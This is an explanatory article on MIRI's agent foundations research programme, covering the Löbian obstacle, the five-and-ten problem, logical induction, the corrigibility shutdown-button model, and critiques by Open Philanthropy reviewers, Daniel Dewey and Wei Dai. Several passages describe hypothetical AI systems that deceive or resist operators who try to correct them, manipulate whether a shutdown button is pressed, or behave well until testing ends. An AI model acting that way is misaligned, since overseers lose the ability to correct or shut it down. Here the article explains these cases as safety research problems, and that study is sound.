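# The dispute over whether agent foundations research was abandoned too early

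## What agent foundations research is and why MIRI began it

Agent foundations research is mathematical and philosophical work on what an agent is and how a system with goals should reason, choose between actions and change itself. Researchers hope the answers will one day let developers build very capable AI that they have good reason to trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made this its main work in 2013 and continued it on a smaller scale after 2017. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024 because MIRI's leaders doubted that the work would yield significant results in time.

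### The alignment problem

Agent foundations research is a response to the alignment problem, the problem of building an AI system, possibly far more capable than any person, that does what people want. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda for MIRI's program, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They expected that developers would not get such a system by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with almost any goal has a reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who might want to correct it. A good goal is also hard to specify. In their example, a system built to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects because its designers never managed to write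 down "without doing anything bad". Greater intelligence would not solve this by itself, because a system could understand what its designers intended without pursuing it, just as humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

### Why MIRI wanted theory first

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing a system thoroughly before using it was essential but not sufficient. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found an unexpected solution, which used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with only the features the experimenters thought relevant would not have revealed this possibility. A system smarter than its testers would presumably find many more solutions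 they hadn't anticipated, and some could be catastrophic.

So MIRI wanted a formal understanding as well as test results. Soares and Fallenstein divided that understanding into knowing exactly what problem a system should solve and knowing why a particular system will solve it. The second requires a system to examine, but researchers could start on the first at once, and most of the agenda is about stating the problem.

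MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 Shannon in effect answered him by describing a program that would search the whole tree of possible moves and so play perfectly. No computer can finish that search, and Soares noted in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. But Shannon's description let programmers see what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

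Soares also explained that MIRI picked its problems by asking what researchers would still not know how to do if the task were far easier. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If the task were only to get high scores out of a box, unlimited computing power would be enough. The program could treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and take the actions that score best on the rest. The box would have to be indestructible, because otherwise the best plan would be to break it open and change the score. Diamond comes with no score, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check their bonds, and it has to keep doing this correctly after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody could write such a program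 for a computer of any size. Soares concluded that the field lacked concepts that faster hardware would not supply.

The agenda made two further assumptions that matter for the later argument. Soares and Fallenstein restricted themselves to problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems, because they thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding what the task is. They also thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They admitted that early work might prove irrelevant, but judged that a smaller risk than not preparing.

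### An agent inside its world

MIRI believed there was no theory of agents that applied to real machines. The standard theories describe an agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it through fixed inputs and outputs. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives every program *q* that could be producing what it observes a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, so short programs count for much more than long ones. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

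In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player sends button presses and receives pixels, can hold the entire game in mind, and has a brain that nothing in the game can touch. AIXI requires even more separation because it is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it can never consider an environment that contains itself.

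A real machine is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world. In the usual account of learning, a Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. But a machine that cannot store even one complete description of its world does not have the true one on its list, so several theoretical guarantees fail. The machine can also rewrite itself or build a successor, so it needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Some of its parts may end up working towards goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of describing such an agent embedded agency.

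Even the rule "take the action with the best expected result" fails here. Suppose a machine knows its own program well enough to prove that it will take action A. The probability that it takes action B is then zero. The usual way to predict the result of B is to compute P(result given B) = P(result and B) / P(B), which is 0/0. The machine needs to compare A with B in order to choose, but this formula becomes less useful for evaluating B as the machine learns more about itself.

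### The four groups of questions

MIRI's work between 2013 and 2018 fell mainly into four groups.

One problem MIRI studied was uncertainty about logic. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. But a person with the full plans for a complicated ball-dropping machine may still not know which chute the ball will come out of. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. Its 2016 method, logical induction, became the program's best-known result.

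In decision theory, the question was how an agent should evaluate actions that it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the agent should betray the copy, even though the copy will do whatever the agent does.

An agent cannot check in advance everything a smarter successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The agent therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general terms. This is difficult because theorems of Gödel and Löb prevent a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system from proving the soundness of a system like itself.

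The last group concerned correctability, which MIRI called corrigibility. The test case was an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

The agenda also included models of the world and the learning of human values. Soares and Fallenstein grouped world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in successors under "highly reliable agent designs", a label that critics later used for the whole approach. MIRI renamed the agenda "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Demski and Garrabrant later described embedded agency as largely a rearrangement of the same problems.

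### Deconfusion

MIRI's researchers repeatedly denied that this research was a plan to build an AI out of theorems. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that they did not imagine future AI systems "being written in second-order logic", and they compared their work to science, as opposed to engineering. They thought the field was using the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers who still had those concepts when they built powerful systems would be in a bad position.

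MIRI called the remedy "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defined it roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not coherently say what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can, without being cleverer, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on.

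MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the same case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that wants to reach the Moon but has no Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. A sceptic objects that nobody will launch a spacecraft from a cannon. A researcher replies that anyone who could aim a rocket at the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

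The analogy explains well what MIRI was trying to do, but it is weak evidence that the attempt would succeed. The reader already knows that orbital mechanics exists and that thinking about cannonballs leads to it, while nobody had comparable knowledge about agency. Soares conceded something close to this in the same 2018 post, writing that for the time being people had to recognize deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

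The research is hard to evaluate, and its defenders did not all agree on what it needed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Issa Rice and David Manheim sorted the arguments for it into four. The most modest is that the work is somewhat useful for understanding AI safety, whatever else people do. The much stronger deconfusion argument holds that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without a clearer understanding of agency, though that understanding need not be an exact theory. The third argument requires an exact theory, good enough to build at least one trustworthy agent from the ground up. The most demanding requires a theory that roughly predicts how any agent will behave, including one that developers trained by methods they do not understand. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between the last two to the difference between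 "there exists" and "for all".

Much of the later disagreement comes from people applying different tests to the same results. A critic who wanted the exact theory can point out that none has appeared. Someone who hoped only for deconfusion can reply that researchers are less confused than they were in 2013, though there is no agreed way to measure that.

### MIRI's phases and the main people

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 MIRI began a separate program, mostly unpublished and heavy on engineering, to find new foundations for AI that people could align. Soares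 said in December 2020 that this program had "largely failed". During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, a change it announced in January 2024. It closed the agent foundations team in June 2024.

Soares, who wrote the original agenda with Fallenstein, is now MIRI's president. Garrabrant was the first author of the logical induction paper. By the spring of 2018 he had also taken over from Soares the job of forecasting each research area's progress that year, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*. Demski worked with Garrabrant on embedded agency and left MIRI in 2024. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth developed their own agendas. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a theory of agents and alignment from the mathematics of machine learning. Wentworth works on natural abstractions, the idea that the world's structure would lead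 many different minds to summarize it in the same way.

Agent foundations research continued after MIRI, which had started the field, gave up its own organized effort. Much of the research appears on the forum LessWrong, where an index of posts titled *Agent Foundations* lists new work by Kosoy and Demski from late 2025 and announcements of conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026.

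That decision was premature if the approach was sound and the few people working on it had not yet had a fair chance to carry it through. It was timely if the research had been worth trying but could no longer produce useful results before very capable AI arrived. It was overdue if the approach was never likely to yield much insight into real AI systems and MIRI had enough evidence to see this years earlier. People who call the decision premature and people who call it timely may think equally well of the theory and disagree only about how much time was left. Those who call it overdue would not have continued the program even if decades remained.

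## What the program proved and what it left unsolved, 2013 to 2018

Which of these verdicts is right depends partly on what the program produced. MIRI's researchers proved a number of theorems between 2013 and 2018, but these were not enough for an engineer to build a trustworthy AI system. Four results, one from each group of questions, show how far the researchers got.

### The Löbian obstacle

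People often rely on their later selves the way an agent has to rely on a smarter successor. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, someone visiting a new city plans the driving route in advance but not the individual steps. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to model this kind of trust with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve further agents. They called the agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

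Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster. The natural argument for building the successor goes like this:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it finds a proof in T that *b* is safe. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
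2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. So anything the successor does will be safe.

The argument fails at step 2. Although the agent already relies on T for its own decisions, it must prove this step within T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ (where □φ means "T proves φ"), then T proves φ. So T can prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved step 2 for every possible action, it would also prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent must therefore check the successor's actions one by one, which it cannot do if the successor is smarter.

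One partial way around this is to give the successor a weaker system. If T⁺ is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, an agent that reasons in T⁺ can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can only approve something weaker still. The agents lose logical strength with each generation, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should do, and the chain of successors eventually ends.

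Another approach is to let agents trust their future selves without a proof that the trust is justified. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, because they can put off a task forever. For example, suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it leaves the job to the next day's self, which it trusts to get the button pressed. The next day's self does the same, so the button never gets pressed.

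By 2018 researchers had some models that avoided both problems, but only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a threshold instead of looking for the best. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic results of that kind only in 2025, in *Understanding Trust*.

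Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had identified a real obstacle, and engineering cannot make the simple argument work. That is useful to know, but it falls far short of a method for building a system. An engineer would also need a tiling result for agents that weigh uncertain outcomes and look for good ones, and some reason to think that the system being built resembles those agents. A system that never proves anything before it acts can build a successor without running into Löb's theorem, but its developers wouldn't have the guarantee that MIRI wanted.

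### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble in a much easier task. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, an agent and a universe, each with access to the other's code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time trying to prove a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

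Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it.
2. According to P, the $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes it.
3. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
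4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, which means it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth nothing. That conclusion is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the long search produced it.

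They also considered the obvious repairs. An agent that looks at the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever it learns would take the $10 in this simple universe. But if the universe is a more complicated program with the same payouts, the shortest proof can again be spurious. Adding uncertainty often fails too, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same error within that 95%. Uncertainty can also make the agent imagine the wrong alternatives. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then turn left for the poor reason that it expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning.

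A better repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from what happens. This works in many cases, but it goes wrong when other people respond to what the agent is like. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. The agent would learn from such experiments that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would lose the job if it stole as a regular policy.

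The result is a precise counterexample to a natural design, but MIRI had no general solution. Demski and Garrabrant thought the example exposed a gap in people's understanding of what it means to ask what *would* happen if an agent did something it is not going to do. They were not worried that future machines would pick up the wrong bill. They acknowledged that humans take the $10 without any theory, and concluded that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet knows how to write down. To use this work, an engineer would need a rule that gives sensible values to the actions a system rejects, and in 2018 there was no such rule.

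### Logical induction

Logical induction, MIRI's answer to the problem of uncertainty about logic, was a more positive result. The problem is that the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim's logical consequences as of the claim itself, even if it has never worked those consequences out. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every arithmetical truth does, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

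*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process publishes proved theorems day by day. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders to buy and sell. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

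A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is proved, every further share is worth $1. The trader risked only what it spent before that day, and its profits have no upper limit, so this market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true, by buying shares in both the sentence and its negation for a total of 80 cents when the two are together worth $1.

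The paper's main example is a distant digit of π. In a series of claims that a certain digit is a 7, the positions grow so quickly that nobody can compute the digits as fast as the claims arrive. Suppose the market keeps pricing new claims at 7 cents, and a trader buys whenever the price is below 9 cents. If no efficient program can find a pattern in these digits, about one share in ten will pay $1, so the trader gets back about 10 cents on average for each share it bought for less than 9. It limits its risk by never holding more than one share in total on undecided claims, but its profits still grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. A trader that sells above 11 cents rules out overpricing in the same way. The argument works for any margin, however small, so the price of each new claim approaches 10 cents long before anyone can compute the digit. Once the digit is known, the price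 of that claim goes to $1 or to nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives them limited budgets and combines them into one large trader, with smaller stakes for those further down the list. On day *n* the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out. Its total gains stay below $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any single efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

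Stable prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. If orders could jump, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. Continuity guarantees a price at which they do neither, which lets logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own beliefs without the usual paradoxes.

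The paper collects properties that earlier researchers had wanted in such a reasoner, and formal versions of ten of them follow from the criterion. For example, a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The proof-based agents of 2013 could not have this kind of self-trust. Of the four results, logical induction came closest to solving the problem MIRI had set itself.

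"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and have an "abysmal runtime". Faster computers would not fix everything, because the guarantees concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor could have absurd beliefs for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion.

"Logical Induction" also proves that there is no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a formula gave, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a missed deadline. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, while the price of any other sentence would end up some distance below $1 and miss a deadline. But no program can decide provability in general,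 so no such formula exists for any logical inductor.

Nobody can direct the logical induction algorithm to work on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it has no mechanism for choosing which questions are worth working on. It also does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say something reasonable about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows any answer. The five-and-ten problem involves the same difficulty, so logical induction did not solve that problem either.

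"Logical Induction" proposed making the method practical by picking a narrow subject, using only very fast traders, and finding approximate prices with standard machine-learning methods. It compared the method to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but whose basic idea, combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. The comparison is reasonable, but in 2016 the paper described the practical version as an empirical question that nobody had tested.

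### The off switch

The work on corrigibility began with the practical worry that an AI could interfere with attempts to stop it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with unknown motives, rigged with explosives, and a person in another room with a finger on the detonator. This does not make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

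Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what indifference would achieve in a small model. The agent acts, people press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The authors wanted five things:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
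5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not work. If the reward is too small, the agent will accept some loss to stop people pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. Penalties for deception and manipulation don't solve the problem either, since the agent then has a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover. The authors compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

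Indifference works by adjusting the reward. Let U_N be the agent's score on its normal goal, U_S its score for shutting down properly, and *a* its first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(*a*), where

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

The first term adds the normal score the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f(*a*) is fixed and only U_S depends on what it does next.

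That meets the first requirement and, on a reasonable reading, the last, but it fails the fourth completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and leaving out the command that stops the machines at shutdown would take slightly less work. Leaving it out makes a shutdown much worse, so the expected value of U_S falls. But f(*a*) subtracts that expected value, so the compensation rises by exactly the same amount. The agent loses nothing and saves a little work. The authors proved that it will always do this, however small the saving and however dangerous the result.

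The second and third requirements also fail. Until it is settled whether the button gets pressed, the agent chooses as if it were certain that the button will not be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not affect the coin.

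In a larger setting the same incentive could be disastrous. If the agent expects people to shut it down in response to what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people so that they won't.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent considered what its action would cause, instead of what it could infer from the button not being pressed. But that fix requires a good account of counterfactuals, which MIRI did not have. They expected the machinery problem to be harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but his agent acts as if it had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

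These theorems show that one formula fails, which leaves open whether a corrigible agent is possible. The authors suspected that no simple combination of the two scores would work. Even with a perfect formula, an engineer would still have to define a safe shutdown. If an agent halfway through constructing a building stopped every machine at once, it could endanger people nearby, but taking everything down first could keep it running for days. The authors had assumed that programmers could write down U_S, and they called that assumption unrealistic. They studied the button as a small model, hoping to learn how to remove bad incentives in general, and never meant to install it in a real machine. They concluded that the problem was still "wide open".

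### What Embedded Agency listed as open

All four problems appear again in *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first published as a series of posts in 2018. The problems are broad, and logical induction had made considerable progress on one of them. But after five years as MIRI's main work, the program had not solved any of the four.

In decision theory, they listed the five-and-ten problem, under the name "logical counterfactuals", and the question of how to act when the world contains copies or good predictors of the agent. They also wanted to combine logical uncertainty with updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.

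A card game shows why updateless decision theory is attractive. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents, because Bob will say one half. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 on every high card. Always hiding the card therefore costs 25 cents on average, while showing the low ones costs 50. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing the card, so it hides the card. However, the theory assumes that the agent could have foreseen every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world cannot do.

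The list's problems about modelling the world included logical uncertainty, switching between detailed and rough descriptions of the same thing, and what an agent should do when it improves its model of the world and discovers that its goal refers to something that does not exist. MIRI had made progress on a related problem, which is that two agents that predict each other by running each other's programs get stuck in an infinite loop. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device and give random answers where a definite one would create a paradox. Agents with such an oracle can reason about each other consistently, but they need unlimited computing power.

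Robust delegation covered trust in smarter successors, learning what people value, and corrigibility. It too had a partial result, Taylor's quantilizer, which limits how hard a system optimizes. People specify a collection of actions they mostly trust, and the system picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of them. If the average error in judging those actions is at most *c*, the system overestimates its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. With the top 1%, that is 100 times *c*. An engineer could compute this bound, but only with a known *c* and a trusted collection, and Demski and Garrabrant had no general way to get either. They added that nothing in particular would make a quantilizer build successors that are also quantilizers, so the tiling problem comes back.

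The last area, subsystem alignment, concerned systems that find solutions by searching through huge numbers of programs. Such a search might find a program that pursues its own goal and behaves well only until testing ends. Demski and Garrabrant gave a mathematical reason why testing alone may not catch this. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, while an unsafe one of the same length prints 1 for a long time and then prints 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay before that 0 grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no practical amount of testing is enough. They suggested looking for problem-solving methods that depend less on massive search, but did not know what those methods would be.

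## Early doubts, and what MIRI said had failed in 2020

Outside experts began assessing agent foundations in 2016, while MIRI was still writing up logical induction. They were mostly unenthusiastic, but the funder that commissioned their reviews kept paying for the work.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, asked MIRI for its best recent research. MIRI chose five papers and results, four on uncertainty about logic and one on systems that reason about themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers.

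Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who built a limited form of self-trust into a real theorem-proving program. Its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done this. After discussing all five items with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

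Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed society within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). Open Philanthropy explained that few people were qualified to judge the research, that other funders were unlikely to support it, and that MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when almost nobody else did.

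The review largely missed logical induction, one of the five results, because MIRI had not finished the paper. Only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed it, from a presentation. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation later reviewed it very favorably. Largely for that reason, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half its budget. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The first verdict clearly depended on which results the reviewers had seen, although one enthusiastic reviewer is not much evidence about a whole program.

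MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, but a funder also had no independent way to find out whether the research was going well.

Nate Soares answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs, and so thought the Löbian obstacle would hardly matter. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said researchers used logic because it was the best tool they had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". But he argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't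 work well either. Another reviewer complained that one of the algorithms would take exponential time. Soares replied that the existing ideal theories of prediction could not run on any computer, so an algorithm that could run at all, even absurdly slowly, was progress.

A third criticism, which is harder to answer, came from an adviser who pointed out that learning to recognize more patterns makes a system more powerful, but a system that misses those patterns can be perfectly safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty. The adviser was discussing an earlier paper, but the point also applies to logical induction. Better predictions about mathematics make an AI safer only if the theory also lets people understand how the AI reasons.

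Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how hard it would be to influence, through basic research, which kind of powerful AI people built first. He thought the first would be harder than the advisers did, and the second easier. The most capable systems of 2026 came out of deep learning, so the advisers were closer to the truth on the second question. The first question is still in dispute.

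### Dewey's 10 percent

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda before publishing his own conclusions as *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017). He agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings nobody could describe. But he doubted that MIRI's theories would provide such a description.

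He gave the work a roughly 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. For AIXI, the obvious candidate, the best evidence he could find was that two accomplished machine learning researchers considered it a useful source of inspiration. Engineers would also have to approximate any such theory to run it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

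Dewey lowered his estimate to about 20% because the research had so few supporters among AI researchers. He considered whether MIRI was bad at communicating with academics. He thought this explained why few philosophers had taken up its decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility and specifying human values, so he concluded that they had looked at the rest and weren't persuaded.

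His last reason was that he was around 75% confident that another approach was better. Developers could train an AI to reason the way people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The AI could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Christiano had argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human values, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed, and a system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and improve.

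Dewey added that if developers needed MIRI's kind of theory, failures in weaker systems would probably reveal this in time. He admitted that some failures would not appear early, such as an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. With this alternative available, he put the chance that highly reliable agent design would be very helpful at about 10%.

Dewey still thought MIRI should continue. He considered a 10% chance of helping with such an important problem worth funding, especially since few other people would do the work, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size. His review is therefore weak support for the view that the closure was overdue, and better evidence that an informed skeptic in 2017 wanted the program to continue without growing much.

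In the comments, Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary of why MIRI prioritized the research. He thought AIXI was a poor test, because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave better examples of useful theory. His example of a small early decision with lasting consequences was from the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not expect most flaws in an AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team was more likely to fail to build the AI, or to see that it was misaligned and be unable to correct it in a reasonable time.

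Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that open problems usually didn't match specific failures in a simple way. A better understanding of counterfactuals, for example, might help developers deal with deception, unstable goals and several other problems. This is a reasonable way to justify basic science, but it makes the research hard to test, because its success can't be judged by whether it prevents one particular failure. Dewey suggested looking for evidence in existing systems. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has to estimate the results of calculations it has no time to finish, so a theory of logical uncertainty might explain how such a program could go wrong.

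Other commenters questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach. Wei Dai, who had first proposed updateless decision theory, worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were at least concrete enough to criticize. He also thought many of their difficulties would eventually appear in MIRI's program. A logical inductor, for instance, can be unreliable in much the same way as a trained neural network. He took this as a reason to work first on the problems both approaches shared.

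Dai also pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored alignment methods based on it. That is a fair concern about the review, although Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. He was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

### Wei Dai's objection

Dai had been making a more fundamental objection for much longer. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to increase human intelligence. He returned to the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), where he criticized what he described as MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a "Friendly AI" powerful enough to change the world. Dai argued that people could have seen at the time that the plan was bad, even if alignment had turned out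 to be technically easy.

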